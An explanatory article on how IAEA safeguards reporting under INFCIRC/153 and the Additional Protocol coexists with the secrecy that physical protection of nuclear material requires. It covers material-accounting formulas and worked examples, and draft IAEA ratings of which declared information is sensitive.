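# IAEA safeguards transparency and nuclear physical-protection secrecy

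## Two systems for the same nuclear material: safeguards and physical protection

Two sets of rules apply to nuclear material in civilian use. Under international safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a state is not turning the material into weapons. Physical protection is the state's own defence of the material against theft and of its nuclear facilities against sabotage. Inspectors and guards need much the same information about the material, including its quantity, type and the room where it is kept. Inspectors can do their work only if the state shares this information with them, but the material is easier to protect when fewer people know these details.

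Some research reactors hold a store of highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, against 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. At the upper end of that range it is bomb material. Other governments want to know whether the state that owns the store has diverted any of it to a weapons programme. The people who run the site want to know whether an intruder could steal it, an employee could carry it out a little at a time, or someone could attack the building. Answering one group's questions does very little to answer the other's, because a government can guard its uranium perfectly and then build a weapon with it, or lose uranium to a thief despite having no interest in weapons.

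### What counts as diversion, and what counts as theft

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states keep the commitments in their safeguards agreements. The main commitment comes from Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every party without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The technical means include on-site inspections, material accounts, measurements, seals, cameras and environmental samples.

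Inspectors look for diversion. Under a comprehensive agreement, the glossary defines this as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, so a rule that required proof of one would be useless. He does not think "purposes unknown" lets the IAEA presume guilt, though. On his reading, the evidence must show that diversion is more likely than not, and the IAEA must first seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. He also argues that a state can divert material it never declared. The 2001 edition of the glossary suggested a narrower meaning, the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. The 2022 wording, which refers to material "required to be safeguarded",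 fits Carlson's view better. The narrower case is the relevant one for a store of declared uranium, where the state itself would be removing the material from peaceful use.

The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, published as INFCIRC/225 since the 1970s, address a different risk from safeguards. Their original aim, as quoted in Kikuchi (2017), *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, was to minimise the possibilities for "unauthorized removal" of nuclear material or for sabotage. After the Cold War, concern spread to radioactive material that could do harm without a nuclear explosion, and the field became known as nuclear security. The IAEA's *Preventive Measures for Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material out of Regulatory Control* describes nuclear security as the prevention and detection of, and response to, criminal or intentional unauthorised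 acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material and the places that hold it. This wider term covers information security and protection against disloyal staff as well as physical protection.

### Who the adversary is

*International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) distinguishes the two activities by whether the facility's owner is the defender or the possible adversary. In physical protection, as in ordinary security, the owner is the defender: the state protects its site against thieves, spies, saboteurs, terrorists and insiders who work there. In safeguards, the possible adversary is the state itself, which owns the uranium, employs the staff, controls the walls on which inspectors hang their cameras, and has daily access to the building that the inspectors lack.

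This difference leads to many others. An insider who steals uranium betrays his government, while an official who hides a diversion is probably obeying his. A state has far more resources than a thief, including a national scientific establishment and the means to hire experts in encryption or covert entry. Johnston and Maerli put the difference at a factor of a million to a billion, which is better taken as a rough indication of scale than as a measurement. Guards have to react to a theft within seconds or minutes and may have orders to shoot, whereas evidence of diversion may surface months later and undergo long analysis before anyone acts on it. A thief risks prison or death, but a state may negotiate its way out of sanctions.

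Their comparison largely leaves out attacks by another country's armed forces. In a footnote they allow that a threat from another state may be an exception to their point about modest resources, and add that military intervention would likely amount to a declaration of war. Their account of physical protection therefore assumes an adversary who is a small group or a single person, and the fences, guards and alarms they describe suit an adversary of that size.

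The IAEA does not guard nuclear material. Maerli and Johnston (2002) write in *Safeguarding This and Verifying That* that the organisation has neither the legal authority nor the means to physically stop a diversion, and that its job is closer to sounding an alarm. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, safeguards prevent diversion only to the extent that the risk of timely detection deters the state. The paper notes that a state could take separated plutonium out of safeguards in the time it takes to move a container from storage.

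### Who does the work, and how firmly the rules bind

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and has three organs. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a Director General. In a 2017 booklet, the US National Nuclear Security Administration counted about 2,550 staff, including roughly 220 inspectors. The Board of Governors consists of representatives of 35 member states, 13 chosen as the most advanced in nuclear technology and 22 elected by region. It usually meets five times a year and makes the decisions on compliance. The General Conference, a yearly meeting of all members, approves the budget and elects the 22 regional members of the Board. The difference between the Secretariat and the Board matters for handling secrets because inspectors work for the IAEA, while governors work for governments, some of which may be rivals of the state under discussion.

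Safeguards agreements legally bind both the state and the IAEA. If inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions. The Board does not need to prove diversion. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, it can report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson counts six states that the IAEA had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

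IAEA safeguards are widespread, but their scope varies by state. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA checks only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, in the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons have to open all their peaceful nuclear material to verification, so the conflict between inspection and secrecy is sharpest there.

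Physical protection has no comparable inspectorate. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at first covered only material in transit, and Johnston and Maerli wrote in 2003 that no treaty dealt with protection inside a country. A 2005 amendment changed this. According to EU Monitor's summary, it requires each party to set up a physical protection regime, pass the laws for it, name a competent authority and apply twelve fundamental principles. Each state still decides how strong its protection should be. Johnston and Maerli reported that the draft under negotiation when they wrote left out peer review, reports to other countries on implementation and compulsory international oversight.

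The detailed guidance, INFCIRC/225, is a recommendation because states regard nuclear security as their own responsibility, according to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025). Many national regulators told NTI's researchers or others that they follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 but not necessarily its wording. This is particularly common in advanced nuclear states that set a required level of performance and leave the method open.

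INFCIRC/225 is voluntary, with one exception. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains that some bilateral supply agreements prescribe it as the standard for the material supplied. It then has legal force between those two countries.

The IAEA also advises states on protection. Since 1995 it has run an advisory service that, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), helps states on request to protect material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The Nautilus Institute's *Current Status of the Insider Threat in the Nuclear Installations* reports that the service recommended in 2014 that South Korea prepare against insider threats, which Korean law had no solid basis for addressing. The IAEA may therefore inspect a country and also advise it by invitation. Its inspection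 findings can end up before the Security Council, but the government is free to decline its advice on protection.

### One word for both activities

The word "safeguards" makes all this harder to follow. Maerli and Johnston complain that American officials use it loosely for domestic work ranging from guarding material to counting it, while the IAEA uses it for checking on states. They quote the physicist Theodore Taylor, who asked in 1967 for a clear definition of what safeguards are meant to do, and say they found none 35 years later. This worried them because they had seen people take seals and other equipment designed for American sites and promote them for international inspections, where the owner is the suspect rather than the defender, without properly examining how a state might defeat them.

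The word "safeguards" is particularly confusing in American regulation, where "Safeguards Information" is a legal category of unclassified but restricted information about how a licensee physically protects its nuclear material and plant, such as its security plans. The term does not mean the information that IAEA inspectors gather, which is more clearly called safeguards-confidential information.

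### Where the two systems collide

Inspection needs a few authorised outsiders to know what is in the store. Protection needs everyone else not to know.

Johnston and Maerli list what states usually keep secret to protect nuclear material: the design of the protection system, the quantity and quality of fissile material at a given location, the date and time of transports, alarm response times, and the number of guards. An inspector checking whether uranium is missing needs only some of this information, namely the quantities and locations and sometimes the transport dates. Johnston and Maerli wrote in 2003 that the question of how much transport information a state could share with foreigners was largely unresolved.

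In principle a state can satisfy both demands by telling only the inspectors. This works as long as the inspectors' organisation keeps the information safe. The state would suffer the theft if it didn't, but does not control the organisation's staff or computers. Inspectors face a difficulty too, because a government that withholds a fact on security grounds may be protecting its uranium or hiding a diversion, and the two can look alike from outside. They cannot simply accept the government's word, because they are there to check the government.

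Other states have an interest too, because they have to decide whether to believe the IAEA's conclusion about the store without ever entering it. According to the Belfer Center paper, too much confidentiality can reduce their confidence.

### How accounts catch thieves

The two systems also help each other, mainly through bookkeeping. Guards and fences face outwards, and an employee with a pass walks through them. Kikuchi, a former executive director of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, doubts that the usual remedies of security clearances and a two-person rule are enough, since terrorists could coerce a trusted employee by taking his family hostage. Accurate accounts offer a check that does not depend on anybody's loyalty in the same way. Staff work out from the records how much material ought to be present, measure how much is there, and compare:

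$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{measured closing stock}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant opens the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. The books show 105 kg. If an employee has been taking 50 g a week, the year-end measurement should come to about 102.4 kg, which is 2.6 kg short. If the measurements are accurate only to within 1 kg, the 200 g he has taken after a month is too little to detect. The loss after a year is large enough to detect, but by then he has already taken 2.6 kg.

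Kikuchi acknowledges both weaknesses, measurement uncertainty and delay, and notes that, according to the IAEA's own guide to accounting for nuclear security, stocktaking may not always reveal a theft in time. He cites the British reprocessing plant THORP, where long-term monitoring of the differences between what shippers sent and what the plant received revealed a leak of plutonium solution. The leak was an accident, not a theft, but it shows that accounting can detect a real loss. He proposes adapting near-real-time accounting, which several Japanese plutonium plants already use for international safeguards. This would involve more frequent stocktaking, instruments inside the process, and smaller accounting areas, so that a small theft is harder to hide in any one of them.

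Safeguards and physical protection use the same bookkeeping, but they differ in how far they trust the plant's management. In an early statement quoted by Kikuchi, the American government presumed that management would follow national policy, so any theft would be small and the work of one or a few people. An IAEA inspector cannot presume this, and has to check the management's books as well as the uranium. Better accounts are also more detailed. Under the IAEA's guide, they should include the quantity, isotopic composition, location and movements of the material, and an outside thief who obtained them would know what to take and where to find it.

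## What a state must declare to the IAEA about its nuclear material

Some of what a plant records about its nuclear material goes to the IAEA. Under INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, a state must run a national system of accounting for the material (paragraph 7) and inform the IAEA about the material and the facility features relevant to safeguarding it (paragraph 8). A separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, gives the working details (paragraph 39). A state declares more under the Additional Protocol, whose model is INFCIRC/540. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints both models.

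A state must fully account for uranium or thorium once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich (paragraph 34(c)), but not while it is in mines or ore-processing plants (paragraph 33). The state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium counting for less than its full weight (paragraph 37). It lists the remaining material subject to full accounting in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect (paragraph 62). The IAEA uses this report to build a single inventory for the whole country, which it updates from later reports and its own checks (paragraph 41).

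### The building comes first

A state describes a facility to the IAEA before any nuclear material goes into it, on a form called the design information questionnaire. Paragraph 43 lists the contents:

- the facility's purpose, nominal capacity, geographic location and business address (43(a));
- its general arrangement, including the form, location and flow of nuclear material and the layout of the important equipment (43(b));
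- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance (43(c));
- the procedures for measuring the material and taking stock of it (43(d)).

The state also says who at the facility is responsible for the nuclear material accounts (paragraph 44). Neither paragraph requires information about guards, alarms or the protection system, but a description of containment covers some of the same walls and doors that protect the material from theft.

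These rules apply to reactors, fuel-cycle plants, separate stores and any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material (paragraph 106). This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 10 kg counts as 8.1 at 90 per cent enrichment and 0.4 at 20 per cent (paragraph 104). For smaller users, the state gives only a general description of the use, the location, a name and address, and the accounting procedures (paragraph 49).

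Under Paragraph 42, states are to provide design information as early as possible, by a deadline set in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements. The original code set the deadline at 180 days before material was due to arrive. A modified version from 1992 requires states to provide the first information as soon as they decide to build a facility. In a June 2026 statement, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Iran still did not apply the modified code and had not produced reports the IAEA had requested on affected facilities and material (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

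After that, the state reports safeguards-relevant changes to the facility early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures (paragraph 45). Buildings change slowly, so an old questionnaire can still describe a plant well long after the stock figures sent with it are out of date.

### Why the accounts belong to a place

The IAEA uses the design information to divide a facility into material balance areas (paragraph 46(b)). For each area, it must be possible to determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves in every transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside (paragraph 110). The IAEA also selects key measurement points, including the inputs, outputs and stores, where the material is in a form that staff can measure (paragraph 108).

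For each area and period, the IAEA has to state how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurate that figure is (paragraph 30). The calculation is the one that can also expose a thief. In symbols, following the definitions in paragraphs 102, 111 and 113, it is:

$$\text{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$$

- MUF is the material unaccounted for.
- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, which is the stock that staff measured at the last stocktaking.
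- X is the total of all increases, such as imports, receipts from other areas and plutonium produced in a reactor.
- Y is the total of all decreases, such as exports, shipments to other areas, measured waste and material used up in nuclear reactions.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period, from the new stocktaking.

The first three terms on the right, PB + X − Y, make up the book inventory, or what ought to be there. Take the invented plant again, with 100.0 kg of highly enriched uranium at the start of the year, 20.0 kg received and 15.0 kg shipped. This time staff measure 104.8 kg at the end:

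$$100.0 + 20.0 - 15.0 - 104.8 = 0.2\ \text{kg}$$

The 0.2 kg may not be missing at all, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 kg for each stocktaking and 0.05 kg each for the receipts and the shipments, and that the errors are independent. The standard error of the result is then

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.16\ \text{kg}$$

A difference of 0.2 kg is only slightly larger than that and would surprise nobody. A difference of 2 kg would need an explanation.

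The calculation works only if every figure refers to a known place. Suppose the plant consists of a vault, with 60.0 kg on the books, and a workshop, with 45.0 kg. Someone has taken uranium from the workshop, and only 39.8 kg is left there. On Monday staff measure the vault and find the full 60.0 kg. That night they move a 5.0 kg container from the vault to the workshop, and on Tuesday they measure 44.8 kg in the workshop. The two measurements add up to 104.8 kg, so the plant again seems to be only 0.2 kg short. Because staff counted the container twice, they missed that the plant holds only 99.8 kg and is 5.2 kg short.

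If the vault and the workshop are separate material balance areas, the operator must record the move as a shipment from one and a receipt in the other. The workshop's book inventory then rises to 50.0 kg while its measured inventory is still 44.8 kg, revealing that 5.2 kg is missing. An operator who wanted to hide the loss could leave the move out of the books. Safeguards therefore supplement accounting with measures such as a seal or camera on the vault door, which can reveal an unrecorded move.

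The size of a material balance area should also be related to how accurately the IAEA can establish its balance (paragraph 46(b)(i)). A measurement error of 0.2 per cent is 200 g on 100 kg but 20 kg on 10 tonnes, so a single account for a large national stock could hide a serious loss. Smaller areas, which Kikuchi recommends to guard against theft, also link each quantity to a more specific part of the building. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information (paragraph 46(b)(iv)), but this provision is for protecting trade secrets, not preventing theft.

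### What the state reports, and when

Once material is in use, the state sends the IAEA accounting reports for each material balance area. An inventory change report covers material that has entered or left the area or changed within it. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred or the state established it (paragraph 63(a)), so the IAEA may not receive the report of a 1 March shipment until 30 April. The report identifies each batch, gives its weight and, where appropriate, its isotopic composition, and names the area it came from and the area or recipient it went to (paragraphs 64 and 101). Plutonium and enriched uranium are reported in grams, and natural uranium in kilograms.

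Notes with the report explain the changes. They also describe planned operations, particularly the next stocktaking, as far as the Subsidiary Arrangements specify (paragraph 64(b)).

At a stocktaking, staff add up the measured or estimated quantity of every batch on hand (paragraph 113). Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA sets the nominal timing of stocktakings separately for each facility, based on its design information (paragraph 46(c)). Within 30 days of a stocktaking, the state sends a material balance report (paragraph 63(b)), which shows the opening stock, the increases and decreases, the book inventory and the new physical inventory. It attaches a physical inventory listing, with a separate entry for every batch (paragraph 67). This listing is the most complete accounting document of what an area held on a particular day.

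The state must send a special report without delay, rather than wait for the next monthly report, if it believes it may have lost more material than an agreed limit (paragraph 68(a)). It must do the same if the containment has unexpectedly changed so much that "unauthorized removal of nuclear material has become possible" (paragraph 68(b)). In the second case, the state tells an outside organisation about a weakness that thieves could exploit, possibly before anyone has repaired it.

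Exports and imports are the main exception to reporting after the event. A state has to give notice of an export of more than one effective kilogram, normally at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping (paragraph 92). Several smaller shipments to the same state within three months count together. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the threshold is about 1.2 kg, while at 20 per cent it is 25 kg. The notice covers:

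- the identity of the material and, if possible, its expected quantity and composition;
- the material balance area it will leave and the state it is going to;
- the dates and places at which staff will prepare it for shipping;
- the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival;
- the point at which the receiving state takes over responsibility.

The importing state gives a matching notice as early as it can, and no later than the day it takes responsibility. This notice includes the place of delivery and the dates of arrival and unpacking (paragraph 95). The notices are meant to let inspectors identify and, if possible, measure the material before it leaves or during unpacking, and seal it before departure. They also record a time and place for material that will soon be outside its usual store. INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent notice for shipments between two plants in the same country, though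 the notes on planned operations might indicate such a shipment.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Reports under a comprehensive agreement cover nuclear material, so they contain little about buildings where the state says there is none. Article 2 of the Additional Protocol extends the declaration to such places. Under Article 2.a.(iii), the state must give a general description of every building on each site, including its use and, if not obvious, its contents. It must also provide a map of each site. The US declaration accidentally published in 2009 was made under this protocol.

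The state draws the site's boundary, but must include co-located installations that provide essential services, such as waste stores (Article 18.b). When it sends the declaration, it may also mark places where it might ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that hide sensitive details (Article 7.b). This tells inspectors in advance where access may be limited, but an outsider who obtained the document would also learn which places the state considers most sensitive.

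The rest of Article 2.a covers activities that could support a weapons programme but do not yet involve accountable nuclear material. The state must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, uranium mines, large stocks of less pure uranium and thorium, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It must also report the locations of exempted material, and of certain waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is no longer under safeguards.

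The protocol expressly does not require detailed accounts for mines, impure uranium and some exempted material. It therefore adds many places to the IAEA's records, but without the gram-by-gram precision of the accounting reports. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and most updates are due once a year, by 15 May, for the previous calendar year (Article 3). If a building's use changes in January 2026, the IAEA may not learn of it through these updates until May 2027. The state reports equipment exports quarterly and gives 180 days' notice before it processes the waste further.

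How much a state must declare depends on which agreements it has in force. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had additional protocols, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives the same total for the end of the year, plus the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Another 12 states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force, among them Iran, which signed in December 2003.

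The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports newer figures from the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year. North Korea, where the IAEA has no inspectors, probably accounts for the difference between 190 and 191. Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had additional protocols. The other 44 have no protocol, so they have no duty to send the maps and building descriptions. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, which gives some idea of how many places are in the IAEA's files.

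A few states report less than the standard agreement requires. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, and its original version suspends even the duty to provide an initial report. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that still use this version. Thirteen states used it in June 2025 and, according to Sada El-Balad, 11 did by the end of the year.

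### From the country to the storage position

"Where is the uranium?" can be answered at several levels of detail, and the declarations answer it in different places.

| Level | Declaration that reveals it | When the state updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Initial report, from which the IAEA compiles a national inventory (paragraphs 41 and 62); destination in an export notice (92(b)) | Through later accounting reports; before each notifiable export |
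| Site | Location and address in the design information (43(a)); site map (Article 2.a.(iii)) | Address when it changes; map every year |
| Building | General layout (43(b)); description of each building (Article 2.a.(iii)) | Before relevant modifications; description every year |
| Storage position | Flow and location of material in the design information (43(b)); batches at a key measurement point (67, 100 and 108) | Design before relevant modifications; batches after each stocktaking, with changes reported monthly |

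None of these paragraphs requires the state to report a shelf or rack number. But a batch is, by definition, a portion of material that staff handle as a unit at a key measurement point (paragraph 100), and a store can be such a point. If the point is a single vault, linking batches to it shows what the vault contains, but if it covers several rooms, their exact location remains unclear. The exact shelf may appear only in the plant's own accounts, and inspectors can examine the records that the plant keeps for safeguards when they visit (paragraph 74(a)).

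Someone with the site map, the inventory listing and the design questionnaire could work out roughly how much of each material was in each part of each building on the day of the last stocktaking. No single document in the table gives all of this information. The site map shows the buildings, the inventory listing gives the quantities, and the design questionnaire connects the two by describing the layout and the places where material is held and moved.

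The older INFCIRC/66 agreements that apply in India, Israel and Pakistan explicitly require routine accounting reports to give the composition and physical form of all safeguarded material and its location on the date of the report (paragraph 39(a)).

### How much information is the minimum

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to requesting "the minimum amount of information and data consistent with carrying out its responsibilities". Information about a facility must be the minimum necessary for safeguarding the material there. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to study it on the state's premises. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards system, which became INFCIRC/66 and predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had almost the same wording for design information.

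The minimum a state must declare depends on the IAEA's responsibilities, and governments have disagreed about how far those extend. The National Nuclear Security Administration says that under a comprehensive agreement the IAEA checks both that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared types, quantities and locations match what is there, and that it is complete, meaning that the state has declared everything it should. The state's accounts and access to the declared material may be enough to check correctness, but to check completeness the IAEA needs to know about places where the state says there is no nuclear material to count.

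In the early 1990s, inspectors uncovered a large undeclared weapons programme in Iraq and found discrepancies in North Korea's first declaration. The IAEA responded by proposing stronger measures. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, several member states objected that these went beyond a comprehensive safeguards agreement and needed further legal authority. The Secretariat then decided to introduce environmental sampling, unannounced inspections and better analysis of information under its existing powers. The measures that needed new authority went into the Additional Protocol, which each state could choose to accept.

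Both sides had a case. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and duty to apply safeguards to *all* material in peaceful activities, which supports checking that declarations are complete, an aim the Board of Governors reaffirmed in 1995. But the detailed duties to provide information mostly concern declared material and the facilities that hold it, and paragraph 43 is hard to read as requiring a state to map every building on a site. The division of the measures into two groups largely reflected this point, which is why a state without the protocol can lawfully withhold a site map that a state with the protocol must supply.

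The IAEA can ask a state to expand on or clarify a report "in so far as relevant for the purpose of safeguards" (paragraph 69), and the two may disagree about what is relevant. The state can take the question to the Board (paragraph 21), and most disputes that negotiation does not settle can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators (paragraph 22). But if the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent to verify that nobody has diverted material, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while the dispute continues (paragraph 18).

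More recently, the IAEA has begun to plan its work around each state as a whole. Its staff identify the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and put more effort into the faster ones and the more sensitive material. By June 2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method for 45 states that have both agreements and for which it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It maintains that the method does not change anyone's rights or obligations. It also reports that the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of these states.

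That gives plant operators some reassurance, but it does not settle the question about information. The method also relies on headquarters staff who collect and analyse information about a state's technical capabilities, and the number of visits does not measure how much they gather.

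## Why physical-protection rules treat the same facts as sensitive

A state that reports its nuclear inventory to the IAEA must also keep much of that information from everyone else. Treaties state this duty only in general terms, and the details come from the IAEA's voluntary recommendations and guidance.

### From treaty to guidance

Article 6 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires each party to protect information that it receives in confidence from another party or through work under the Convention. If a party gives information in confidence to an international organisation, steps must be taken to protect it there too. A party may withhold information if national law forbids disclosure, or if disclosure would endanger the state's security or the physical protection of nuclear material.

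Article 6 of the Convention requires a state to protect only information it receives from others, so it does not require a state to keep its own inventory secret. The article also lets a state withhold information, but only if the Convention itself would otherwise require it. The duty to send the IAEA an inventory listing comes from the safeguards agreement, so on this wording a state cannot cite Article 6 to refuse the listing.

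Fundamental Principle L of the 2005 Amendment covers a state's own information. Under it, the state should set requirements for protecting the confidentiality of information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise physical protection. Parties have considerable discretion because they must apply the Amendment's principles only so far as is reasonable and practicable. Principle L does not list the information to be protected, so each government has to decide whether a leaked inventory would compromise protection.

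Under INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the 2011 version of the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, the state should specify what information needs protection and how strict the protection should be. Only people who have passed a trustworthiness check and need the information for their work should have access to it. Information about possible weaknesses should get especially strong protection, and national law should include sanctions for people who break confidentiality.

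The recommendations in Revision 5 also serve as guidance on meeting obligations under the Convention and its Amendment, according to the IAEA's 2018 guide *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. A government can choose different measures without breaking the treaty, though it would probably start from Revision 5 when working out what Principle L requires. Revision 5 may change soon, since the WNTI, which represents the nuclear transport industry, lists it among four basic security documents that the IAEA is revising (WNTI, 2025).

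The most detailed advice is in the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), number 23-G in the agency's Nuclear Security Series. The ratings for individual kinds of information come from a draft of its replacement, the IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), and are still proposals. The October 2025 version had reached Step 12 of the agency's process, which includes final editing, and GRS's *NST070*, a 2026 status page from a German reactor-safety organisation, still showed it at that step. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author for an IAEA conference in May 2026 (date from VCDNP, 2026, a Vienna research centre), also called it a "circulated draft".

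### How the draft rates what a state declares

Annex II of the draft lists kinds of information and whether each might need protection for its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot see the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can get it when they need it.

The IAEA organized this list around the work of security staff and regulators rather than the paragraphs of a safeguards agreement. Some rows of the table below match the list exactly, such as the design information questionnaire, which the annex mentions by name. For others, such as export notices, the table gives the nearest category.

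| Information in a state's safeguards records | Nearest category in Annex II | Suggested sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Design information questionnaire (paragraph 43 of INFCIRC/153) | The questionnaire itself | Confidentiality |
| Material balance areas and key measurement points (46(b)) | Their description and location | Confidentiality |
| Batches in a physical inventory listing (67) | Quantity, type and form of material in specified locations, including exact locations | Confidentiality and integrity |
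| Inventory change reports (63(a)) | Stored data on material flow and inventory | Integrity |
| Material unaccounted for in one area (63(b)) | The same figure | Availability |
| Material unaccounted for across a whole site in a year | Annual site figure that does not reveal the area concerned | Not sensitive |
| Nominal capacity (43(a)) | Capacity and throughput of a facility under IAEA safeguards | Not sensitive |
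| Geographic location (43(a)) | General map of a facility's position and limits, without its contents | Not sensitive |
| Site map and building descriptions (Additional Protocol, Article 2.a.(iii)) | General map, or layout of places that could hold material | Not sensitive, or confidentiality, depending on the detail |
| Dates and places in an export notice (92) | Transport security plans, including routes and times | Confidentiality and availability |

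Broadly, the annex suggests that outsiders may know where the plant is, how much it can process and how well its material accounts balanced over the year, but not what each part of the building contains. It treats radioactive waste the same way. The storage sites and combined quantities are not sensitive, but information that identifies the waste in a specific building is.

Two rows in the annex appear to be exceptions to this pattern. Data on flows and inventories are rated only for integrity, and the figure for a single material balance area is rated only for availability. These ratings do not mean that a plant could safely publish the data. The IAEA warns that most sensitive categories need a combination of protections, even where the annex lists only one. Elsewhere, the draft gives accounting information on the quantity and form of nuclear material as an example of sensitive information.

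The ratings also apply to whole documents, which may contain harmless facts. A design information questionnaire is rated confidential as a whole, even though it includes the plant's location and nominal capacity, which are not sensitive on their own. A government could release those two entries and keep the floor plan secret. If it treated every line of the form as confidential, it would withhold more than the annex suggests.

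Most of the reasons given for "not sensitive" are that the information is already public, so they deserve some caution. General maps are online, many states publish annual site-wide figures for unaccounted-for material, and throughput is often public, "particularly for nuclear power plants". This shows what governments have been willing to publish more than what would help a thief. The annex puts throughput for power stations and plutonium fuel plants under one heading. A power station's throughput is of little use to someone looking for separated plutonium, but a plutonium fuel plant's throughput gives some idea of how much plutonium passes through it.

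A rating of "not sensitive" refers only to nuclear security. The IAEA notes that information may need protection for other reasons, including safeguards, so the rating does not entitle the agency to publish what a state has told it in confidence.

### What disclosure gives an adversary

According to the draft, disclosed information can help someone choose a target, plan theft or sabotage, and judge what the act would achieve. It can also help someone who already has the material misuse it.

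Safeguards records would help a thief most in choosing a site and finding the material there. Figures for quantity and type would let him compare sites and ignore those with nothing worth stealing. A description of where staff keep and move the material would then save him much of the searching. Without the records, he would have to watch the site or recruit an employee, which takes time and gives the guards a chance to notice him. Secrecy therefore helps the defenders even if a determined group could eventually learn the same facts.

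The owner of information may underestimate its value. In the IAEA's example, a plant operator sees little value in the configuration details of a safety control system, while an attacker sees a weakness in them. The agency concludes that protection should match the most serious consequence anyone could cause with the information. This is sensible for a vault plan, but applying it without regard to likelihood would make nearly everything secret, which is presumably why the draft also calls for protection in proportion to risk.

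Information also stays sensitive for different lengths of time. A shipment's planned departure time loses most of its value to a thief once the shipment has arrived, and the IAEA accepts that ordinary document controls can be impractical for such short-lived information. A plan of a storage facility may stay useful until the facility is rebuilt, so the annex includes old information that is still relevant.

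### Records that someone has changed or blocked

Keeping the accounts confidential does not protect against an employee who already has access to them. StJohn-Green and his co-author argue that the 2015 guide focused on containing documents, with too little on people who falsify information or make it unavailable. The IAEA describes that guide as covering integrity and availability too, so the disagreement is probably about emphasis.

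The invented plant from earlier shows why integrity matters. Its year-end measurement exposed an employee's theft of 2.6 kg of highly enriched uranium. Now suppose that the employee can also edit the shipping records, and changes the 15 kg shipped to 17.6 kg:

$$100 + 20 - 17.6 - 102.4 = 0\ \text{kg}$$

The books balance, and the stolen uranium appears to have gone to a customer. Comparing the books with the customer's own records, which show a receipt of 15 kg, would expose the false entry. An earlier report to the IAEA would also expose it, if the plant had sent one before the employee changed the file. Reporting to the agency creates another copy that a spy could steal, but it also makes it harder for an insider to falsify the domestic record. The IAEA's copy doesn't protect against a state that falsifies its accounts before reporting them, so inspectors then have to rely on their own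 measurements and on reports from other countries.

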